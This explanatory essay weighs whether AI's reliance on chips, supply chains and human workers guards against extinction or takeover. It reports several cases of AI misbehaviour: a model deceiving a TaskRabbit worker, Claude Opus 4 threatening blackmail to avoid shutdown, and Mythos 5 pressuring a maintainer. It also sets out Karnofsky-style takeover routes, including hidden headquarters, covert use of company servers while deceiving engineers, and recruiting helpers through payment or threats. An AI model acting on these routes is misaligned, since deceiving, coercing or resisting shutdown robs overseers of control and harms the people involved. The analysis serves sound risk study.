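| What counts as a lost chip | Annual loss | Chips left after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Every interruption in the Llama 3 run, whatever its cause | 17.3% | 26% |
| GPU and memory faults in that run | 9% | 52% |
| The same faults, less the 22.7% that a restart might cure | 7% | 60% |
| The same faults, less the 73% that a restart might cure | 2.5% | 84% |
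| GPU and memory faults in Meta's newer job | 3.2% | 80% |

The first row is too pessimistic because it counts software bugs and loose cables as dead chips. Its rate is close to the one in Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, one failure per 50,000 hours of GPU use. That figure is useful for estimating how often a job stops, but it is a poor measure of chip lifespan. The two rows that allow for restarts are also rough, since the studies behind them covered training failures of all kinds. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a set of unsigned research notes, estimates a rate of 4% a year for faults that require physical replacement, but its compilers found no source that reports the rate directly.

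The last row may be too optimistic. Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times the rate per chip in the smaller job. If GPUs and their memory caused the same share of these failures, the annual rate would be back near 9%.

None of these studies followed chips until they wore out. The failure records of Titan, an American supercomputer that shut down in 2019, cover a longer period of more than six years. Of the 19,319 GPUs in a cleaned version of the data, *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 1,127 whose first failure was a lost connection to the rest of the computer and 3,093 whose first failure was an uncorrectable memory error, together 22% of the total. GPUs near the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, probably because they ran hotter. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance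 Functions* (2025) excludes a newer batch of Titan's GPUs because it seems to have failed by a different process. It is therefore risky to assume that chips fail independently at a constant rate, because a bad batch or a hot room can destroy many at about the same time.

People who think chips wear out much faster often cite a claim that a heavily used GPU lasts "three years at the most". The blogger Sean Goedecke traced the claim to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google architect, so it is much weaker evidence than the measured rates.

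A chip is also useless if the machine around it breaks. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If every failure needed such a repair and nobody came to do it, between a fifth and nearly half of the hardware would be out of use within a year.

Network links are harder to judge because published figures differ so much. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that assumes each link lasts five years (43,800 hours) on average, so the first failure among 100,000 links should come after about 26 minutes. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between servers and switches in Alibaba's data centres fail each month. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 links would go almost 13 hours between failures, and about 95% of the links would still work after seven years. Alibaba's figure is better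 evidence because it comes from machines in use, while the five-year lifetime is an assumption.

An AI could keep running on a large cluster despite frequent hardware failures. Conventional training makes all the chips work in step, so a single fault can halt the job. But a finished model can run as many separate copies, each on a small part of the cluster, so losing one doesn't stop the others. If software could keep moving work onto healthy machines, failures would reduce the number of copies gradually.

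Software already does much of this work. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times during the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, and automation handled the other interruptions. But when a program removes a broken server from a job, it switches to a spare, and the spares run out without technicians to repair the broken servers.

Some faults are also difficult to find. In Meta's newer job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including chips that produced wrong answers without reporting an error. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and some investigations took days. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of older A100 and newer H100 chips, found that the longest-lasting errors accounted for 91% of the computing time lost to GPU errors. A capable AI might diagnose such faults as well as an engineer does, but it would still need someone to install a new part if one was required.

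Storage drives wear out too, though fairly slowly. The storage company Backblaze reported that 1.57% of its hard drives failed in 2024. Shared defects could be more serious than wear because they can affect thousands of identical drives in a short time. At Meta, a fault in the built-in software of some solid-state drives switched them to read-only mode.

The closest real experiment to a data centre without staff is Microsoft's discontinued Project Natick. In 2018 the company sank a sealed cylinder containing 864 servers and filled with dry nitrogen off Scotland's Orkney Islands. When Microsoft raised it two years later, the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. The company suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into things had helped. So computers can run for two years without anyone touching them, and human contact may even make them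 fail slightly sooner. But Natick got its electricity by cable from Orkney's grid, which people ran, and its servers lacked the hot, densely packed accelerators of a modern AI site.

### What it takes to replace a chip

Without new chips, even a site with permanent power would slowly lose computing capacity. If 9% of the chips were lost each year, 15% would be left after 20 years. At 3.2% a year, about half would be left. These figures extend the formula well beyond any data, and ageing could make the losses much worse. An AI could delay the problem by storing spares or taking parts from other computers, but it would eventually need a factory to make new chips.

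An advanced AI chip passes through an unusually long chain of specialists:

1. Miners extract the raw materials, including very pure quartz. Much of the best comes from around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped the mines in 2024. Manufacturers use it to make the crucibles in which they melt silicon.
2. Other companies, several of them Japanese, grow the silicon into crystals and slice it into wafers.
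3. A chip plant, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, prints circuits on the wafers over several months and hundreds of steps. For the finest patterns it needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each has more than 100,000 parts from a supply network of thousands of companies, and ASML's engineers work alongside the plants to keep the machines running.
4. Memory makers, most of them in South Korea, produce the stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins these to the processor.
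5. Workers assemble the finished parts into servers, then ship them, install them, and connect the power and coolant.

The people in this chain include truck drivers, crane operators, pipefitters, electricians and the technicians who keep a plant's water and air almost perfectly clean. Each supplier depends on others, and a plant can stop because it lacks one gas or one replacement pump. Workers learn some of what they know only through practice, so an AI that had read every manual might still not know how to do the job. Data centres could run on stored parts for years after the chain broke, but a chip plant would lose its power and clean air within days, and restarting it would be far harder than keeping it running.

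### The argument from embodiment

Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued in 2023 that AI poses no risk of extinction because it depends on people. He starts from the view that evolution selects for competence, meaning the ability to survive and reproduce, regardless of intelligence. Most competence involves no understanding. For example, bacteria thrive without knowing any biochemistry, and people digest breakfast without knowing how.

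Fix then argues that AI depends on people, who design its "metabolism" and deliver its energy. He says nobody knows how to build robots that repair their own circuits and forage for power. In his view, a mind needs a body, and apparently only an immense amount of evolutionary trial and error can produce one that sustains itself. He concludes that without such a body the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero", and that the worst a rogue AI could do is make people unplug it.

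Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, argues against the same fears in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can match people at almost any mental task. Mueller regards AGI as an illusion that distracts governments from the real problems of digital policy. His objections include that superior powers of calculation would not give a machine unlimited power over the world, and that people wrongly imagine machines with human-like goals and an urge to preserve themselves.

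The engineering evidence supports much of this. An AI does not get a power station or a chip plant by becoming more intelligent, and today's machines would fail without people. But Fix exaggerates how quickly they would fail. He says that ChatGPT would last a few seconds at best if people stopped the repairs and cut the power. Cutting the power would stop it almost at once, but if people only stopped coming to work, the servers might run for days, and a solar-powered server might run for years.

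His remark about pulling the plug assumes that someone notices the need to pull it, which took OpenAI about eight days in July 2026.

His claim that only evolution can produce a self-sustaining body is also weaker than the rest of the argument. Engineers have often matched evolution's results by different means, as with flight, and a machine economy would not have to imitate a living cell. Whether robots could soon do the necessary work is a separate question.

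### Why dependence might not prevent the killing

The argument from embodiment establishes that a present-day AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. To conclude from this that no AI will kill everyone, we must also assume that an AI will not do something that ends its own operation. Fix does not defend this assumption. He is not unusual in this, since Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76% of the conclusions they extracted from podcast interviews.

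Evolution gives the premise little support. Natural selection removes organisms that destroy what they live on, but only after they have destroyed it. A parasite that kills its host, for example, may then die too. Over many generations, selection favours parasites that spare their hosts, but an AI capable of killing everyone would not have gone through generations of such selection.

An AI could also misjudge what it needs, and the more hidden its dependence on people is, the less its self-interest protects them. Fix stresses that most of the work of staying alive is invisible to the creature that depends on it. The same is true of a data centre, which relies on coal bunkers, water treatment and tree trimming. An AI might correctly conclude that it could operate the grid's computers but forget that people have to keep branches away from the power lines. Claude models made a much simpler mistake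 in Anthropic's tests when they took real companies for practice targets.

Or the AI might not care whether it survives. If an agent can achieve its goal by Friday, a power failure on Saturday doesn't affect that goal. The attack on Hugging Face served a short-term goal of this kind, getting a good result on a test. An AI that someone had instructed to do as much harm as possible might accept its own destruction.

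Two popular objections to the warnings are therefore hard to combine: that an AI would have no drives of its own, and that it would spare people for fear of losing its electricity. Mueller denies that machines have an urge to preserve themselves, and Pinker says much the same about an urge to dominate. If they are right, an AI would lack one motive for attacking people, but also one motive for sparing them. A critic can still argue that an AI without drives would have no reason to kill anyone.

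People who warn of extinction often expect an AI to resist shutdown for the sake of its goal. By that reasoning, its dependence on people matters more. An AI that has a goal extending over decades and understands how chips reach a data centre has a strong reason not to kill the people in the supply chain. As long as this dependence lasts, it therefore best restrains the systems most likely to worry someone who accepts this theory.

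Dependence on people also limits what an AI could do after human work stopped, whatever its goals. Any plan that needed large data centres to track down survivors or direct drones for months would fail if the data centres stopped running within weeks. RAND's researchers therefore list the ability to keep operating without human maintainers as one of four requirements for an AI to cause extinction. This limit does not apply to harm that continues by itself, such as a pathogen already spreading between people.

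AI's dependence on people offers some protection against extinction, and that protection is strongest against an AI that has long-term goals, understands its own supply chain and needs to keep acting until the last person is dead. Such an AI would also have good reason to look for a way around this dependence, either by keeping some people at work or by waiting until robots could replace them.

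## Check whether an AI that needs people could still take power

An AI could take power without losing its electricity if it could keep people working. Human rulers also depend on other people's work, and some have governed with very few people of their own. In the early twentieth century, about a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service administered some 300 million people for Britain, while Indian clerks, soldiers and railway workers did almost all of the work. An AI might likewise get people to maintain it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them, until machines could replace them.

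### Karnofsky's account of a takeover

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out this possibility in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagines AI systems that are about as good as people at research and planning and that, for whatever reason, cooperate to overthrow humanity. They would not need to be superintelligent, because there could be so many of them. If training such a system takes 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, the computing that went into training would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year:

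10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

At first the copies would mostly behave well, because people could still shut down their servers. They would look for what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run without risk of shutdown. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land with money the AIs had helped them earn, so to the authorities it would all look like ordinary human property. Some allies might act under blackmail, and others might believe a sincere promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. A headquarters with enough weapons and supporters might deter an attack, as many small countries do.

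Karnofsky's own figures cast doubt on his view that a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs, at least with recent hardware. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips performs roughly 8 × 10^15 operations a second and draws about 10 kilowatts. By his figures, it could run about 80 AI copies, at 125 watts each. Running 300 million copies would take about 37.5 gigawatts, or some 40 data centres the size of Colossus 2. A hidden site drawing one megawatt could run 8,000. Better chips and software would raise the number a site could run, perhaps greatly, but for now a headquarters with a huge AI population would probably be too large to hide.

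His other suggestion avoids this problem. The AIs could stay on a company's servers and appear to do its work while using the machines for their own purposes. They would need no recruits, because the electricians and pipefitters at a data centre already maintain AI systems for wages and would have no reason to stop if a system's aims changed without anybody noticing. This is the most plausible part of the argument, since the workers would only have to keep doing their usual jobs. However, the AI would have to deceive the company's engineers for as long as it needed the site.

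Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a takeover that relies much less on human helpers. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and in November 2025 he discussed it on The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy and the economy. Its host, Nate Hagens, objected that an AI that wrecked the world economy would lose its own electricity, and asked whether AI systems knew that they needed it. Soares replied that anyone could ask ChatGPT what it needs to keep running and get the answer. He then described a scenario in which companies achieve their stated aim of building robots that run mines, factories and data centres. When Hagens doubted that robots could soon take over the millions of tasks people do, Soares conceded that it would take some time, but said that computers run much faster than brains.

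Hagens came back to the fragility of global supply chains. Soares said he would welcome the delay if their collapse stopped AI from developing, but he didn't expect AI to need so much power forever, since a human body runs on about as much as a large light bulb. According to *Resources for Chapter 5* in the book's online supplement, he expects AI to stop depending on people because they "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem".

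Soares mostly predicts that AI will stop depending on people, whereas Karnofsky describes how an AI could gain power while it still depends on them. Showing that robots will take decades would answer much of what Soares told Hagens, but in Karnofsky's scenario it would only make the AI's human allies more important.

### Whether people would help

Public evidence of AI systems hiring people is limited, and humans usually arranged the hiring. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model clearly deceived the worker into helping, but a researcher carried out the steps on the web and prompted the model along the way.

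In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran a longer trial in which Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude could pay Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts. At one point it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service. Models have improved a good deal since then, but an AI that made such mistakes would have trouble keeping a conspiracy of human helpers together.

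Money is probably not the main obstacle to an AI taking power with people's help. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* describes how the investor gave the money to truth_terminal, an AI social media account that said it would "pay some humans to help me out". According to Stein's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the account later became a millionaire after cryptocurrency traders created a token based on its posts. But Andy Ayrey, who made the system, acknowledged curating its public announcements. An AI can therefore attract money, though this one had a person's help and didn't hide that it was an AI.

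A criminal case gives a better idea of what a remote employer can get people to do. North Korean computer specialists have posed as Americans to get remote jobs, and they needed people in the United States to host the laptops that companies sent out. One Arizona woman kept dozens of these laptops running at her home. Over about three years, the scheme placed workers at more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. Investigators took years to catch her, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. However, North Korea had a functioning state to fall back on when she was caught, which an AI might not have.

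Persuasion is the means with the most direct experimental support. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters more here because people gave up money rather than only reporting a change of opinion. But donating is a single, lawful act, so the result doesn't show that an AI could get somebody to guard a secret server for a year, or to carry on after learning what the server was for.

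But an AI would not have to persuade most people. If one person in 100,000 were willing to help it knowingly (an invented figure), an AI that talked to 100 million people could find a thousand helpers. It would also approach 99,999 unwilling people for each willing one, and some of them would tell somebody. It could do better by first looking for people who already trusted it. On The Great Simplification, Soares described users who come to believe they are in a partnership with a chatbot and who pass coded messages between AI systems online. He called this the silliest possible version of AI recruiting people. Hagens thought it was better evidence about some human brains than about AI, and Soares agreed that this was true for now.

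AI models have also made threats in experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in charge of email at a fictional company, where it could read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid shutdown, and everyone in the scenario was fictional. The British tests of July 2026 produced a real case, in which Mythos 5 put pressure on a software maintainer. These results show that models can make threats, but not that the threats would work for long. A blackmailed official has a strong motive to find out who is responsible, and the AI has to keep the official frightened for months.

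Most people who helped an AI take power might never know they were doing so. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could watch their work, advise them and coordinate many people on a complicated project. Forethought presents this as a way to raise productivity, which it may well be. But a worker who gets instructions one step at a time does not need to know the purpose of the whole project, and neither does the manager who bought the system. So an AI could direct a lot of human labour without anyone being loyal to it, as long as each task looked legitimate.

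### When switching off AI harms people

People can also come to depend on AI. If hospitals, banks and delivery companies could no longer work without it, shutting it down would hurt the people the shutdown was meant to protect. Sienicki and Sienicki treat control as a property of a whole system, and they list distributed systems, human dependence and the problem of detection among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough. A system may run on machines with many owners, so no single person can switch all of it off. Someone who does have the authority may not dare to use it, because patients would die. And people won't use a switch until they know there is a reason to.

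Ordinary software has already caused this kind of trouble. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone treatment. People repaired most of the damage within days because they knew how the systems had worked and could restore them. A society that had run its logistics through AI for ten years might no longer have the old software or staff who understood it.

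Skills can fade faster than that. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in about 28% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, but in only 22% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and the doctors could still do the job. But it suggests that doctors' ability to work without AI can decline within months of its introduction, and hospitals would notice only if they measured it.

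*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops the broader version of this worry, in which people lose influence without any AI planning a takeover or even breaking a rule. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Institutions can also weaken the checks on one another. For example, a company that no longer depends on human labour can use its wealth to influence the government that regulates it.

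Soares similarly says that people have a say in society partly because they contribute to it. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing citizens' work. Many are autocratic, which fits the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work can evidently survive a loss of economic leverage. An optimist can reasonably hope that democracies would tax AI profits and keep their elections. That hope is weaker if AI also does the work of the police, the army and the civil service, because people in those jobs could refuse to carry out an order to cancel an election.

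Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating delegation itself as disempowerment. People who hand over decisions may keep the right to overrule them, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A hospital could test whether it has kept this control by working without AI for a weekend, and a bank could do the same with its payments. If they could not manage it, or did not dare to try, being able to switch the AI off would already be less useful than it looked.

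### How people could resist

Unlike servers, human helpers can change their minds, talk to a journalist or stop coming to work. Suppose that each helper who knows about a plot has a 1% chance every month of telling somebody who acts on it. Five helpers would keep the secret for a year about 55% of the time, and fifty would do so about 0.2% of the time. The 1% is arbitrary, but a secret is harder to keep when more people know it, which is a strong reason to doubt that a large conspiracy of informed people would stay hidden. This argument barely applies to helpers who do not know what they are part of, because they have no secret to reveal.

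Open refusal works better when many people take part. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Chenoweth later found that the nonviolent rate had fallen to about a third since 2010. So refusing to cooperate has often brought down rulers who depended on their subjects, but rulers appear to have become better at surviving it. Soldiers and police have often decided the result by changing sides. An AI that ruled through human soldiers would face the same danger, but one that controlled enough armed drones might not.

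People would also have to agree to stop helping the AI. Technicians who walked out of a data centre would need to know that the AI was hostile and have support from others who depended on its services. An AI that monitored their messages could offer some of them a pay rise and spread rumours about the rest. Human employers and governments have used both methods.

Investigators can trace payments, though it may take them years. After thieves took about 120,000 bitcoins from the Bitfinex exchange in 2016, American investigators followed the funds through a public record of transactions, and in 2022 they arrested a couple and seized over 94,000 of the coins. An AI that had to make payments for years would risk being traced in the same way, but it might accept that risk if it needed the money for only a few months. Electricity use could reveal a sizeable secret data centre, but a one-megawatt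 site uses about as much as a small factory and could pass for one. Tracing is least useful when the AI runs openly on its developer's servers, because the company already expects the electricity bill.

Bateman and Soares (2025), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, debated whether police and intelligence agencies could treat an escaped AI like a drug cartel. Jon Bateman, who hosts the podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, noted that governments already monitor and attack cartels. He added that people would be watching an AI as it gained power, whereas early humans had no cleverer species watching them. Soares granted that people might recover from some early losses of control and that human scrutiny improves their chances. But he replied that a much smarter system might have ways to win quickly, and that governments rarely respond as well as they could. He recalled that people once assured him no AI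 would be allowed on the internet, and that developers then connected AI systems as soon as they could.

His answer shifts from present systems to far more capable ones, so it isn't clear which of them the argument is about. For agents like those of 2026, the comparison with a cartel seems about right. Cartels are brittle too, since members get drunk and boast, yet some have controlled territory for decades while depending on local farmers, drivers and officials. They survive partly by paying and frightening people. But few have taken over a national government, and none has taken over the world.

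AI systems might also restrain one another if companies and governments used some of them to watch the rest. Karnofsky thinks this would not help if the AIs all had goals that differed from people's and were willing to work together. The book's supplement, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, suggests that advanced AIs might make deals by inspecting each other's minds for honesty or by jointly building a new AI that both trusted. People could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a treacherous one.

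Nobody has shown that AI systems can do any of this. Hundreds of agents did cooperate in the attack on Hugging Face without inspecting each other's internal workings. But they were all OpenAI models working on the same kind of test, so the episode is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies, with different aims, would cooperate or report each other.

Finally, an unreliable agent is bad at keeping secrets. A current AI managing hundreds of human helpers would probably make mistakes that exposed it, which is a good reason to doubt that any could run such a scheme for long. But somebody would have to recognise what the mistakes meant, and OpenAI's staff failed to do that before the July attack.

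### Power without extinction

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares humanity after the arrival of superintelligence to mice that legally own a city and are supposed to be obeyed by its human residents. It predicts that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, whatever the law says. The comparison works only once AI can do without people, because the human residents don't need the mice. The same page also mentions a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn, which is a better comparison for the period before that. He needs her eggs, so he feeds her and keeps her alive, but she has no say in what happens to the eggs, or to her when she stops laying.

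An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better against being killed than against being ruled. An AI that needs power stations needs the people who run them alive, but it may lose nothing by giving them orders. It could also recruit people to help it rule by offering them a good life afterwards, whereas hardly anyone would knowingly help to exterminate humanity. The protection covers only the people whose work the AI needs and the farmers, doctors and others who keep them working, so an AI could let a great many other people die without losing its electricity.

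None of this shows that an AI could seize power with human help. According to a sceptical review in Lawfare, the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled include whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Nothing in the record of 2026 settles that question either. Takeover here also means that people cannot win power back. As long as an AI needs people, they can still try to regain it by refusing to work, so the AI's hold on power would be permanent only if it could keep preventing or defeating such refusals.

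An AI that took power while it still needed people would not have to depend on them forever. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra discusses when AI might become self-sufficient. An AI in power could reach that point sooner by directing people to build factories and robots, and many of them would presumably be glad of the work. Once the machines could run without people, a strike would no longer threaten the AI, and it would have lost its practical reason to keep people alive.

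## Check how soon machines could do the physical work themselves

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed on Planned Obsolescence that AI will have stopped needing people when AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She thinks AI might pass this test within five years, and more likely than not within ten. In Asterisk, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but mostly disagree about how quickly that will change.

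### The jobs machines would have to do

Cotra's test covers every job that AI depends on, including many that nobody thinks of as part of the AI industry.

| Work | What machines would have to do | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Run the plants and the grid, supply fuel, replace broken lines and transformers | Software handles much of the balancing; crews do the repairs |
| Mining and materials | Dig and refine quartz, copper, lithium and rare earths | Driverless trucks haul ore at some large mines; people maintain them |
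| Chip making | Grow silicon, slice it into wafers, run and service the lithography machines | Automated carriers move wafers around the plant; technicians service the tools |
| Construction | Build data centres, factories and power stations | People do most of the work or drive the machines that do it |
| Repair | Find and fix faults anywhere, including in spaces designed for human bodies | Sensors and drones find many faults; people fix nearly all of them |
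| Making more machines | Make robots, their parts, and the tools that make the parts | Robots weld and assemble; people set them up, supply them and repair them |

Without the last of these, the machine workforce would shrink as robots wore out. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots since 2001, and its plant can reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. But the parts come from suppliers who employ people.

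The test also depends on what work machines are already doing. Even if an AI could run a power station through robots, that ability wouldn't help it survive if the people running the station died and no robots were there to take over. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining people are. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, though nobody has counted them.

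### Robots in late 2026

The world has plenty of robots, but few could take over an unfamiliar job. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number of industrial robots in operation rose 9% in 2025, to 5 million. A typical one is an arm that repeats a programmed movement at a fixed station. The federation, which is the industry's trade body, forecasts steady rather than explosive growth in installations, from 655,000 robots in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

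Humanoid robots are the main candidates for the odd jobs between the fixed stations, because they can in principle use tools and buildings made for people. About 7,000 full-size humanoids, taller than 140 cm, were sold worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most do specialised work, and they often need a person to operate them remotely. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) reports that many of them don't do productive work yet. Research institutes and companies bought some to collect training data, and carmakers' pilot projects usually involve a few robots, sometimes dozens.

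Sales have since risen steeply, though the counts differ. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites the research firm Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. For the same half-year, The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) cites over 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* (2026) cites about 25,000 from the market researcher IDC. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Estimates vary even for a single manufacturer, Unitree, from about 5,000 to more than 7,000.

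It is also unclear how much work these robots do. Smart Analytics Global classes over 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, up from about half the year before. But Webtekno says one of the biggest sources of demand was the "robot schools" the Chinese government set up to train AI for physical work.

One of the longer factory trials of humanoid robots took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Figure AI, which made the robots, reported in late 2025 that they had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over 11 months, running for about 1,250 hours. A full-time worker would work that many hours in roughly eight months. The robots did one repetitive task, and their forearms failed more often than any other part.

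Language models have also struggled to direct robots, even when the robot needed no hands. Andon Labs, which ran the shop trial with Anthropic, tested this in *Butter-Bench* (2025), using a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner. The models had to steer it around an office and do the tasks involved in a request to pass the butter, such as finding the right package and noticing that the person who asked had moved. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. The robot only had to drive around, so such a large gap supports Cotra's view that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. However, the models in that test are now a year old, and scores on such tests have often risen quickly.

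### From 50,000 robots to a billion

Lee imagines that replacing human labour would take between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Getting from *N* robots to a billion takes log₂(10⁹ ÷ *N*) doublings. Starting from 100,000, that is 13.3 doublings, which would take about 13 years if the number doubled every year and a little over three years if it doubled every quarter.

Counterpoint expects humanoid shipments to pass 50,000 in 2026, which is a better starting point than a round 100,000. Other counts change the answer less than one might expect:

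| Starting number | Doublings to a billion | Time at one a year | Time at one a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (full-size humanoids sold in 2025) | 17.1 | 17.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 50,000 (humanoids expected to ship in 2026) | 14.3 | 14.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 100,000 (illustration) | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 million (industrial robots in operation) | 7.6 | 7.6 years | 1.9 years |

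The last row is generous, since most industrial robots can't do general work. An error of a factor of two in the starting number adds or removes only one doubling, so the disagreement among market researchers matters far less than the doubling time. Humanoid shipments have recently doubled about every six months by Smart Analytics Global's figures, but from a tiny base. The firm expects about 60,000 in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which is a doubling every 16 months. Bank of America expects 90,000 and 1.2 million, or a doubling every 13 months. If shipments grew at a constant rate between those years, manufacturers would ship between 1.1 and 2.4 million humanoids from 2026 through 2030.

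A billion may be far more than self-sufficiency requires. Suppose today's AI population depends on 50 million people, and robots replaced them one for one. Starting from 50,000, the number of robots would have to double ten times. At one doubling a year, that would take until about 2036, close to Cotra's own median forecast. Fewer robots could be enough if they worked day and night, but more would be needed if they were slow or often broke down.

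Robots would also need replacing. If each lasted three years, maintaining a population of a billion would take about 333 million new robots a year, compared with the roughly 90 million cars and trucks the world now makes annually.

Tesla's experience shows what can limit the doubling time. The company took only 46 days to remove two car lines from its factory in Fremont, California, to make room for its Optimus humanoid, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, nearly as many as Bank of America expects worldwide in 2030. But Tesla still has to get some 10,000 components and production parts working properly, and its supply of rare-earth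 magnets from China is limited. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) reports that the hand remains the hardest part to develop and that Tesla hasn't said how many robots it has built. Musk had hoped to make about 5,000 in 2025, so the new target deserves some scepticism.

Magnets would limit the later doublings more than the early ones. A humanoid needs very roughly 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, and the world makes around 250,000 tonnes a year. Bank of America's 1.2 million robots would use less than 2% of that. A billion would use 12 years of production at that rate, so building them would first require many more mines, refineries and magnet plants.

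### The case for fast growth

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes the most careful numerical case for fast industrial growth. He assumes an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, and argues that it could also operate robots. He then uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast industry could grow. Today, extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them. If factories could make robots to do this work, they could put most of their output into building more factories and robots.

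Binder finds that output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change this, because they make up a small share of output. Growth would be slower at first. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also projects that robot factories would double about once a year at first, then faster.

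*AI 2027* needs much faster growth than that. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, and by mid-2030 machines no longer need people. Suppose that 150,000 humanoid robots exist when superintelligence arrives and that machines need 50 million to be self-sufficient. The number of robots would have to double 8.4 times in two and a half years, or about once every three and a half months.

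*AI 2027* points to the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to make weapons. American military aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. In the fastest year, 1941, output roughly tripled, doubling about every seven months. So the best-known example of rapid conversion reached about half the speed *AI 2027* needs, and only for a year. At the wartime average, growing from 150,000 to 50 million robots would take until the spring of 2036.

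A superintelligence might do better than wartime planners, who had to recruit and train millions of workers. But it would also have to rely on human workers at first, because there would be too few robots to convert the factories.

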